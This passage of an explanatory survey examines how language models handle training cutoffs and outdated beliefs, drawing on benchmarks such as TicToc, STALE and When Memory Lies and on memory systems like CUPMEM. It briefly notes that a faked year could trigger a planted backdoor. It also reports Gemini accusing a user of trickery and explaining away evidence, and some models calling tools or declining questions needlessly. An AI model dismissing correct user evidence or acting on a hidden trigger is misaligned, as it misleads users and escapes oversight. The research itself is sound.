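The year a model states directly comes from a later stage of training, in which developers train it on example conversations. Before that stage, two versions of the open model OLMo2 gave years that averaged 2011 and 2016, and their answers varied with the wording of the prompt. Afterwards both gave 2023, the most common year in the examples. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in the examples and retrained the smaller version, it gave the year as 2223.

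A model that is told the date can state the year correctly and still use verb tenses that don't fit it. Given the instruction "The current year is" followed by a year between 1900 and 2250, a version of OLMo2 trained to use such instructions stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses implied the right year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B adjusted its tenses best among the other models tested, at 53.3%.

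A model told the date may still use it in practice. Most of the target years were decades away, whereas a deployed model is usually wrong about the date by only a year or two. When van Adrichem and colleagues told the small OLMo2 model that it was 2029, its choice of tense matched 2029 exactly, but when they told it that it was 2041, its tenses matched only 2024. Choosing "was" or "will" is also a much narrower task than deciding whether a fact might be out of date.

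A model that isn't told the date could still make a better guess than its training cutoff, because people only use it after its release, which comes months later. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 four months after its stated cutoff, and OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B thirteen months after its own. If a developer releases a model six months after its cutoff and people use it evenly for a year, the average message arrives a year after the cutoff, and none arrives less than six months after it.

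### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. The model insisted that it was still 2024 and, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove otherwise. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. The model accused Karpathy of trickery and apologised once it could look up the date.

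Users have described similar cases. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model called dates in 2025 "far in the future" in its reasoning and blamed the user's system clock. When asked about this, it apologised and said that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when Gemini 3 was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter, its reasoning treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

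We can't tell from these anecdotes how often the error occurs, but they show a worse failure than Sally's. Sally gives up her belief about the marble as soon as somebody tells her it has moved, whereas Gemini had evidence that time had passed and explained it away.

Some suspicion of a stated date is reasonable, since users invent scenarios and a model without internet access cannot check a calendar. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that an attacker could also change the apparent year to trigger hidden behaviour planted in a model. But a model should demand more proof only when the claim is more surprising. The claim that it is 2025 is unsurprising to a model that expects a year or more to have passed since training, so only a model that is nearly certain it is still 2024 has reason to suspect a trick.

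### What developers tell models to assume

Developers can use a system prompt, a text placed before the user's first message, to give a model the date and advice on handling its training cutoff. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff. It tells Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026 would if talking to someone from" the current date, which the software fills in. Claude should answer questions such as who holds an office with its latest information, note that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. The prompt also states that Claude "often can't know either way and says so" when asked about events that may have happened after the cutoff.

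The prompt comes close to telling the model that it has left the room. Like the extra sentence in Ackerman's list of who knew what, this makes it harder to tell whether the model would have allowed on its own for changes it had not seen.

Information in a system prompt can go out of date too. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells the model that Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, after Opus 5's training data ended. It warns that "things may have developed since this notice" and tells Claude to look for newer information if it can search.

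The programmer Simon Willison tracks changes to Claude's system prompts. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), he notes that the current date appears only once in the Fable 5.1 prompt, near the end. In an earlier post, he explains that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president because the model would otherwise deny it. Yet according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 ran until August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Willison attributes the denial to the model's cutoff combining badly with what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. A model can evidently keep outdated beliefs even when its training data includes some newer text.

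Published prompts cover only some uses. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that they apply to some chats with web search turned off, and that updates to them do not reach developers who build on Claude through its API. Those developers have to supply the date themselves.

### TicToc: should the agent look again?

The second gap matters most for agents, models that can call tools such as search engines and booking systems. An agent that looked something up earlier must decide whether to rely on the result or look again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) introduces TicToc, a test of this decision. It has 76 scenarios, of which 29 have low time sensitivity (published regulations), 25 medium (hotel rooms) and 22 high (stock markets).

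In some conversations, the user asks again for information the agent has already retrieved, or asks a question that depends on it. In others, the agent has changed something, and the user may ask whether a booking still holds or repeat a request that failed earlier. Cheng and colleagues wrote an example of each type for every scenario, had GPT-4o generate more, and filtered the results with another model and by hand. This left 1,864 conversations, each ending with a question from the user.

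Every message had a timestamp, and each conversation had three versions that differed only in how long the user waited before the last question. The table shows the average wait.

| Time sensitivity | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| High | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly in each of the 5,592 versions, with two options for those who were unsure. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions on which people clearly favoured one or the other, so models are tested only on cases that people found easy.

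The score is the normalised alignment rate, or NAR:

NAR = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

TP is the number of cases in which people wanted a tool call and the model made one, and FN is the number in which they wanted one and the model didn't make it. TN is the number of cases in which people wanted a direct answer and the model called no tool, and FP is the number in which it called one anyway. If people want a tool call in 100 cases and a direct answer in 200, a model that calls a tool in 70 of the 100 and in 90 of the 200 scores ½ × (70/100 + 110/200), or 62.5%. A model that always calls a tool scores ½ × (100/100 + 0/200), or 50%, and a model that never calls one also scores 50%.

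### What the timestamps changed

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models. Without timestamps, most scored close to 50% and the best just above 55%. We can learn little about the models' judgement from these scores, because the three versions of a conversation are identical without timestamps.

With timestamps, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but none scored above 65%. Most models also called tools more often, both where people wanted a call and where they didn't, so they had become more cautious in general rather than more cautious when a fact was likely to have changed.

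Models may have trouble working out the time between two timestamps, so Cheng and colleagues also tried stating the gap directly, as in "2 minutes passed". This made no difference for most models and added at most four percentage points for the rest. The difficulty therefore seems to be in deciding what the gap means for the fact in question.

Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. This was still true when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar time gaps. The models may be using the number of messages as a rough measure of elapsed time, which would mislead them when a user sends ten messages in two minutes or a single message after a month away.

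In TicToc, as in the apple scenario, no sentence reports a change, and the agent has to doubt something it saw for itself. But TicToc has no matching questions about whether somebody else's information is out of date, so it cannot show whether models have more trouble judging their own. It also measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about how quickly a fact changes. The models it tested are now old. The most advanced included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

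### Reasoning, reminders and training

Written reasoning helped the best models in Ackerman's game, but it made little or no difference in TicToc. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, then searched the reasoning traces for references to time. Elapsed time should have decided the models' answers, but fewer than 4% of the traces contained a timestamp, and only 9% to 16%, depending on the model, contained any word about time. In Ackerman's game, by contrast, successful traces restated who had left the room.

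Some models also failed to follow their own reasoning. In 25% of all cases, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 called a tool after its reasoning had ended in a decision to answer directly. These cases made up 61% of its unwanted calls. In the three largest versions, this happened about 2% of the time.

Reminding the models in the system prompt to be aware of the elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples of when to look again raised the scores of o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most of the other models. For at least those two models, part of the problem was applying what they knew.

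Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour a preferred response over a rejected one. They trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26, and all five improved greatly. The models could not have memorised the test scenarios, and a rule based on the gap alone would not have been enough, since three minutes is short for a hotel room and medium for a share price. But the conversations and gaps came from the same generator, so it is unclear how far the improvement would carry over to real users.

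Timestamps on messages also don't cover the time an agent spends working. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models' estimates of how long a multi-step task would take them were five to ten times too long, and their estimates after the task were even further off. An agent that misjudges its working time this badly will struggle to judge the age of something it read at the start.

If an agent controls a computer by looking at screenshots, its view of the screen can be out of date within a few seconds. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) counts an action as stale if the screen changes significantly between the agent's last screenshot and its action, for example because a window opened while the model was choosing where to click.

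### Supplying elapsed time directly

Software may leave a timestamp out of the prompt, the model may overlook it in a long context, or a user may contradict it. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests giving a model the elapsed time as a number that never appears in the text.

They first converted the number of seconds, τ, into 31 features. Thirty of these are sine and cosine waves of different speeds, which work a little like the hands of a clock, with fast ones to separate seconds and slow ones to separate days. The last is log(1 + τ), which simply keeps growing. At several points in the network, the features then altered the activations h:

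h′ = h + α(γh + β)

Here γ and β depend on the elapsed time, and α controls how strongly they act. α is zero at the start of training, so the model behaves exactly as before. Siavoshian and colleagues left the original weights of Qwen2.5-3B unchanged and trained only these additions and a small adapter, about 0.3% of all parameters.

The prompt described a situation, such as a stored web page that is valid for an hour, and the model chose one of four actions, such as reusing or refreshing the page.

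| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained with the hidden number, correct time | 93% |
| Same model, time set to zero | 55% |
| Same model, time taken from another example | 33% |
| Trained with the time written in the prompt | 99% |
| Untrained, time written in the prompt | 37% |
| Untrained, no time given | 37% |

The model relied on the hidden number. When Siavoshian and colleagues supplied a wrong time and the options included the action that time implied, the model chose that action in 88% to 92% of cases. This reliance is a risk, because a faulty clock would usually lead the model to the wrong action.

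The older approach of writing the time in the prompt worked better than the hidden number once the model had trained on it. Without that training, the model gained nothing from a written timestamp, much like the weaker models in TicToc. The hidden number also didn't help much with an unfamiliar rule. In training, the model had seen questions about when a usage limit resets only in combination with other conditions, and its accuracy was 51% when they appeared alone. Siavoshian and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code is more reliable for simple expiry checks, since a program can compare the elapsed time with the limit.

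ChronoState also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is judging how long information stays valid. Its prompts state this period, so the model only has to compare two durations. In practice, nobody tells a model how long a hotel room will stay free or an apple will stay in a box. TicToc requires the model to judge that for itself, and even stating the elapsed time explicitly hardly helped.

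### Checking too often

An agent could avoid relying on old information by looking everything up again each time. Two small models in TicToc, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, came close to this, calling a tool in almost every case even without timestamps. But a second lookup is unnecessary for facts that don't change, such as the radius of the Earth, and every unnecessary call takes time and may cost money.

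Models can also be too cautious about their training. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 29% of Pęzik and colleagues' questions about events before its first measured drop, though it may have been unable to answer some of those anyway. A model that puts its cutoff years too early, as GPT-OSS-120B did, has reason to distrust things it knows. To prevent a milder form of this caution, Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 tells Claude to mention its cutoff only when it is relevant.

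A good policy weighs the cost of looking again, c, against the loss from acting on an outdated fact, L. If facts of a certain kind change at an average rate r, the persistence formula gives a chance of 1 − exp(−rt) that one has changed after time t. Looking again is worthwhile when this chance multiplied by L is greater than c, which is the case once

t > −ln(1 − c/L) / r.

Here r is again the average rate at which the fact changes, and t is the time since the last look. If a mistake is ten times as bad as having to check, the right-hand side is about 0.105/r. An agent should then look again after about one second for a share price that changes every ten seconds on average, and after about six months for a regulation that changes every five years. If it rechecked everything once an hour, it would rely on share prices up to an hour old and read the regulation more than 4,000 times before it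 needed to.

The formula also shows why giving a model the time is not enough. The timestamp supplies t, but the model has to estimate r from what it knows about prices, regulations and hotel rooms, and c and L from what the user is trying to do. A patient's heart rate can be worth rechecking when a film's starting time is not, even if both are equally likely to have changed.

Checking by repeating a tool call can sometimes do harm. In one type of TicToc conversation, the agent has already made a booking and the user, who has apparently forgotten, asks for it again. Calling the booking tool a second time might reserve a second room. An agent unsure whether the first booking still stands should look it up before trying to book again, because looking it up changes nothing.

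## Agents whose memories or surroundings have changed

Nothing in the apple story suggests that anyone has touched the box, and in TicToc the only clue is a timestamp. Agents that keep notes, maps or user histories often get more evidence of change. A user may mention something in passing, a booking tool may return an error, or the agent may walk back into a room and see that a chair has moved. The agent then no longer has to expect a change without evidence, which is the hard part of the self-knowledge task. But it can still miss the sign, or notice it and act on the old information.

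### A leg cast and a bicycle commute

The least obvious sign of a change is a remark about something else. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user tells an assistant that they love their daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. In a later conversation, they complain that a doctor wants their leg cast to stay on for at least six more weeks, but they never say that they have stopped cycling. The assistant receives both in a history of 50 conversations, totalling about 152,000 tokens, and the rest of the history is unrelated to the change.

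Each scenario comes with three questions, which makes 1,200 in all:

- *Noticing.* Does the user still commute to the office by bike? An answer passes if it recognises that the old information may no longer be valid.
- *Rejecting a false premise.* Since the user enjoys their bike commute, can the assistant recommend a new scenic route for tomorrow?
- *Acting.* The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow morning and asks for the best way to get there.

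In half of the scenarios, as with the leg cast, a change in one fact undermines another. In the other half, the fact itself changes, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.

| Percentage correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact itself changes: noticing | 92 | 76 | 35 | 30 |
| Fact itself changes: rejecting the premise | 30 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
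| Fact itself changes: acting | 71 | 39 | 29 | 11 |
| Another fact changes: noticing | 69 | 42 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Another fact changes: rejecting the premise | 14 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Another fact changes: acting | 55 | 23 | 17 | 1.5 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far higher than the other eight language models, and the median score was 14.6%. GPT-5.4 usually failed to notice the change, even when the question was about the outdated fact.

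Chao and colleagues conclude from the gaps between the three questions that models can recognise an outdated belief yet fail to apply that recognition. This may overstate what the models recognised, because each question went to the model in a separate run, and asking whether the user still cycles to work prompts the model to look for a reason why they might not. A model that recommends a scenic route may never have considered the leg cast. The wording of the request did make a large difference to Gemini, which acted correctly in 71% of cases when the request left the old fact open, but rejected the premise in only 30% when the request assumed that the old fact still held.

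Attention patterns in two Qwen models also suggest that the models update little as they read. Tokens in the later conversation hardly attended to the earlier one, while tokens in the question attended to both. Correct answers were associated with relatively more attention to the later conversation. The samples were small, and attention alone cannot show what caused an answer.

Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, the expected answer is that a user who finds a scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat has left Portland, though they could be on holiday. The scoring is less of a concern. Another language model scored the responses, agreeing with people on 95.8% of 240 and being slightly too strict on the rest. The models answered in free text and could have reasoned before answering, but the scores are not broken down by whether they did.

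### When the old and new facts sit side by side

A long history may not fit into a model's context, so many agents use memory software that stores notes and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. Even when the software retrieves the new fact, the model may not use it. Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems, and the best, LightMem, scored 17.8% overall. On the questions with a false premise, LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but the model still answered wrongly in 99% of those cases.

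The errors began when LightMem stored the new information. Its search found the matching old note in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of these notes as needing an update. In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. The model said that the user had moved when asked directly, but when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it gave them, because the old note ranked first among the retrieved notes and the highest-ranked note about Austin was tenth.

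Agents can make mistakes even when the user states the new fact outright. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents office tasks spread over several sessions. For example, a customer might agree to a partial refund in one session and revise the amount in the next, and the agent must pay the revised amount in a third. The table shows how often an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini completed such tasks with different kinds of memory. The ranges cover customer support, IT operations and personal assistance.

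| Memory | Success when the fact has been revised |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Full transcript of earlier sessions | 95–100% |
| Search for similar passages | 35–70% |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 70–100% |
| List of facts, with old values overwritten | 75–100% |
| List of facts plus search | 50–80% |

When agents used search, the retrieved passages included the latest value in 55 cases, but the agents acted on it in only 30. Mishra and Mishra describe the other 25 as cases of an agent ignoring information it has, which would mean it failed to act on a change it had been told about. But search can return the old and new values together without showing which came later. Choosing between them at random would be right about half the time, close to the agents' 55%. Agents given the full transcript, which shows the order of events, almost always used the latest value. The agents with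 search may have lacked only the time stamps that Pollock gave OSCAR.

### Changes in the middle of a task

A change can also interrupt an agent while it is working. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks designed so that such a change makes the original plan fail, for instance because a tool returns an error or an expected result doesn't appear. In one example, an agent is buying the cheapest available flight when the prices change. In some tasks, no plan can succeed after the change, and the agent has to tell the user so.

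The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the tasks. Hui and colleagues identify three recurring errors. Agents carry on as if the old state still held ("stale-state execution"), misdiagnose what has changed, or adapt their plan without checking that it worked. Only the first is a failure to notice or act on the change, since an agent that misdiagnoses a change has registered that something is wrong.

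The overall score is a poor measure of how common stale-state execution is, because the tasks also require long plans and correct use of unfamiliar tools. The results also don't separate models that reasoned in writing from those that didn't.

### Looking for what has moved

Agents do much better when their task is to find the changes, provided that their surroundings are described in text and not shown in images. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two reasoning models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, explore three connected rooms containing twelve objects. The researchers then moved or turned four of the objects and sent the models back to find out which. In one version, the models received descriptions such as "chair, front-left, near", and in the other they received images. Both models had room for long written reasoning.

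Zhang and colleagues also measured "belief inertia", the tendency to stick to an old belief after seeing evidence against it. Belief persistence, by contrast, lasts only until such evidence arrives. For an object that has moved, the measure is

inertia = cos θ × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

The angle θ is between two arrows that start at the object's true new position, one pointing to the model's old belief about where the object was and the other to its new belief. The distance between the two believed positions is d, and σ is the typical size of the model's errors about objects that haven't moved. For example, if a chair moves four squares east and the model now places it one square east of the old position, both arrows point west, so cos θ is 1. Here d is one square, and if σ is also one square, inertia is exp(−½), or 0.61. If the model overshoots and places the chair five squares east of the old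 position, inertia is practically zero. When errors are in random directions, inertia also averages out to about zero.

For an object that has turned, inertia is simply the share of cases in which the model gives the same direction as before.

| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding moved objects (F1, %) | 98.4 | 98.8 | 68.0 | 82.5 |
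| Finding turned objects (F1, %) | 97.9 | 98.7 | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| Inertia, position (× 100) | 12.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 14.4 |
| Inertia, direction (%) | 5.5 | 7.9 | 68.9 | 51.1 |
| Unnecessary steps at the end | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

The F1 score combines the share of real changes that a model found with the share of its reported changes that were real. Both models found nearly all the changes and had little inertia with text, but they missed many moved objects and most of the turned ones with images.

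The figures for direction are weaker evidence of inertia than they look. When first shown an object in an image, GPT-5.2 gave its direction correctly only 34% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 44%, while guessing among four directions would give 25%. A model that cannot tell which way a chair is facing, but always gives the same answer for that chair, would have an inertia of 100% without holding on to an earlier belief. It would be failing to notice the change, and more reasoning about a misread image is unlikely to fix that.

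During the first exploration, when nothing had moved, the models often replaced a correct position with a wrong one, so they didn't rely too heavily on their old beliefs in general, either.

Since the models knew they were looking for changes, the experiment doesn't test whether they would have expected any. Another part of the study comes closer to the apple story, although it asks about places the model has never seen, not places whose contents it once knew. Zhang and colleagues showed each model an empty map with several marked points and asked which points it had not yet seen. In the text version, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 64.5% and Gemini 3 Pro had 79.2%, so both had a partial record of the gaps in their own observations.

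### A hole in plain view

In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had models cross a frozen lake, an 8-by-8 grid, without stepping into a hole. The model had 64 notes, one for each cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". Some cells had changed from ice to hole, or the reverse, since the notes were made. At every step, the model also received the correct current state of the whole grid. This is the strongest sign of all that a note is out of date, and the model could have ignored its notes without losing any information.

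There were three levels of change. At the first, the changes were scattered over the grid and about six notes were wrong. At the second, the changes came in clusters and about nine notes were wrong. At the third, cells changed during the walk, and about nine notes were wrong by the end. The table shows the results for the clustered changes, with the grid given as text. Each entry covers 250 walks.

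| Reached the goal / died (%) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.6-Plus | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 29 / 28 | 54 / 30 | 80 / 8 | 83 / 2 |
| All notes | 14 / 74 | 40 / 50 | 80 / 12 | 75 / 22 |
| Notes checked once, all together | 16 / 66 | 49 / 35 | 78 / 10 | 83 / 10 |
| Notes checked in batches of ten | 33 / 32 | 50 / 31 | 82 / 10 | 83 / 10 |

GPT-4o died more than twice as often with its notes as without them. The walks on which it died with all its notes lasted only 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for a successful walk, which fits the idea that the notes led it straight into a new hole. Part of the difference in death rates arose because GPT-4o ran out of steps on 43% of its walks without notes, and an agent that dithers is less likely to fall in. But it also reached the goal twice as often without notes, so the notes clearly did harm.

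GPT-4o could spot the outdated notes when asked to compare them with the text grid, with an F1 score above 0.91 at the first two levels, but it still followed outdated notes when choosing its next move. As with the three questions about the cyclist, we can't tell whether it noticed a conflict and followed the note anyway, or never compared the note with the grid.

The harm was much smaller for Qwen3.6-Plus. When cells changed during the walk, GLM-5.1 did slightly better with all its notes (97%) than without them (93%). GPT-4o is an old model that returned a single move at each step, so its deaths are weak evidence about agents that reason at length.

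When the current grid came as an image, some models failed at an earlier stage. Qwen3.6-Plus still spotted outdated notes well (F1 of 0.89), but GLM-5.1's F1 fell to 0.07. In one case, GLM-5.1's note described a cell as safe ice, but the image showed a dark hole. The model wrote that the image "clearly" showed light blue ice and reported 100% confidence. It seems to have described the note instead of the image.

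### Searching for a knife already in view

Agents that write out their reasoning can still fail to take in what they have just observed. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do household tasks in a text world and write out their reasoning before each action. One agent saw a knife on the countertop, then wrote that it still needed to find a knife and went to look for one.

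Wang and colleagues collected 100 such cases and probed what the agents believed at each point. They added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether the key is in the box, and measured how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no". They then subtracted its preference when it saw the question without the history. If the preference is 2.0 without the history and 1.5 with it, the history has shifted the preference towards "no" by 0.5.

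Before the agent acted, its belief was close to neutral. After acting but before seeing the result, it held a strong, mistaken belief about the result. Seeing the result moved the belief in the right direction, but on average not far enough to make it correct. When the researchers added a true description of the situation to the history, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more tasks.

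These agents failed to take in a change they had observed, even though they reasoned in writing. This only slightly weakens the hope raised by Ackerman's game, in which the best models solved the self-knowledge task once they could reason first. The trained agents in the study have only 1.7 or 3 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the 100 cases because the agent had ignored an observation. Unlike the belief about the apple, the mistaken beliefs were also never true. They were expectations about what the agent's own action would do.

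GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost no trouble revising their beliefs from text when they could reason and knew to look for changes. The clearest failures of strong reasoning models in these studies involve images.

### Removing what is no longer true

Software can handle some outdated memories before the model has to choose between old and new values. In Mishra and Mishra's tests, overwriting the old value was enough for most tasks with revised facts to succeed. Using search alongside the list of facts made results worse, apparently because it retrieved the old values.

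Overwriting doesn't help with the cyclist, because the note about the leg cast doesn't give a new value for the commute. Chao and colleagues responded to their results by building CUPMEM, a memory system that therefore also searches for notes that depend on what has changed. It works in three steps.

1. When a conversation ends, a model extracts whatever has changed and files it under one of ten areas of life. The leg cast goes under health and mobility.
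2. The system searches that area and others that the change might affect, such as routine and transport. For each old note it finds, the model decides whether to keep it, replace it, mark it as stale, or record that the current state is unknown.
3. When a question arrives, the system checks what the question takes for granted and answers only from notes that are still active.

With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gain came from noticing outdated facts, where it scored about 90%, and rejecting false premises, where it scored 75% to 78%, up from zero. On the questions that required action, it scored only 32% and 43%, below Gemini's 71% and 55%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from invalidating old notes and how much from checking the premise of each question. CUPMEM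 also costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, and relies on a fixed list of topics suited to facts about a user's life.

On the frozen lake, checking the notes in batches before setting out cut GPT-4o's death rate from 74% to 32%. Checking all 64 notes at once only lowered it to 66%. Using the true answers to remove exactly the right notes was no better than checking in batches, so most of the remaining deaths probably come from poor navigation. But throwing all the notes away worked about as well as checking them. The test cannot show how much checking helps when the notes contain something the agent can't currently see, which is the usual reason for keeping notes.

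Wang and colleagues instead have the agent write down what it expected its last action to do, compare this with what it observed, and then revise a short description of the situation. Prompting models to do this raised success rates by 3.3 percentage points on average, and training small models to do it raised them by 10.4. For DeepSeek V3.2, the gain was 4 to 8 points when the model otherwise acted without reasoning, but only 1 to 3 points when it already reasoned before each action. Having the model reflect several times used more tokens and worked less well (46.3% against 49.8% on one set of tasks), so the comparison itself seems to help. However, the observation is already in the prompt when the model writes down what it expected, so the comparison doesn't quite test a prediction.

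Training on examples can also help agents cope with interruptions. Hui and colleagues removed common errors from 2,212 recorded attempts, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the edited attempts, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model completed 27.2% of their tasks, about as many as the far larger GLM-5.1 but fewer than Claude Opus 4.6.

All of these methods respond to new evidence, and a player who has left the room gets none. CUPMEM's marker for a fact whose current state is unknown would help that player most, but CUPMEM sets it only when a later conversation makes the old fact doubtful. To cover unseen changes, CUPMEM would also have to set the marker when the agent leaves other people alone with the box, or when a note is older than facts of its kind usually stay true.
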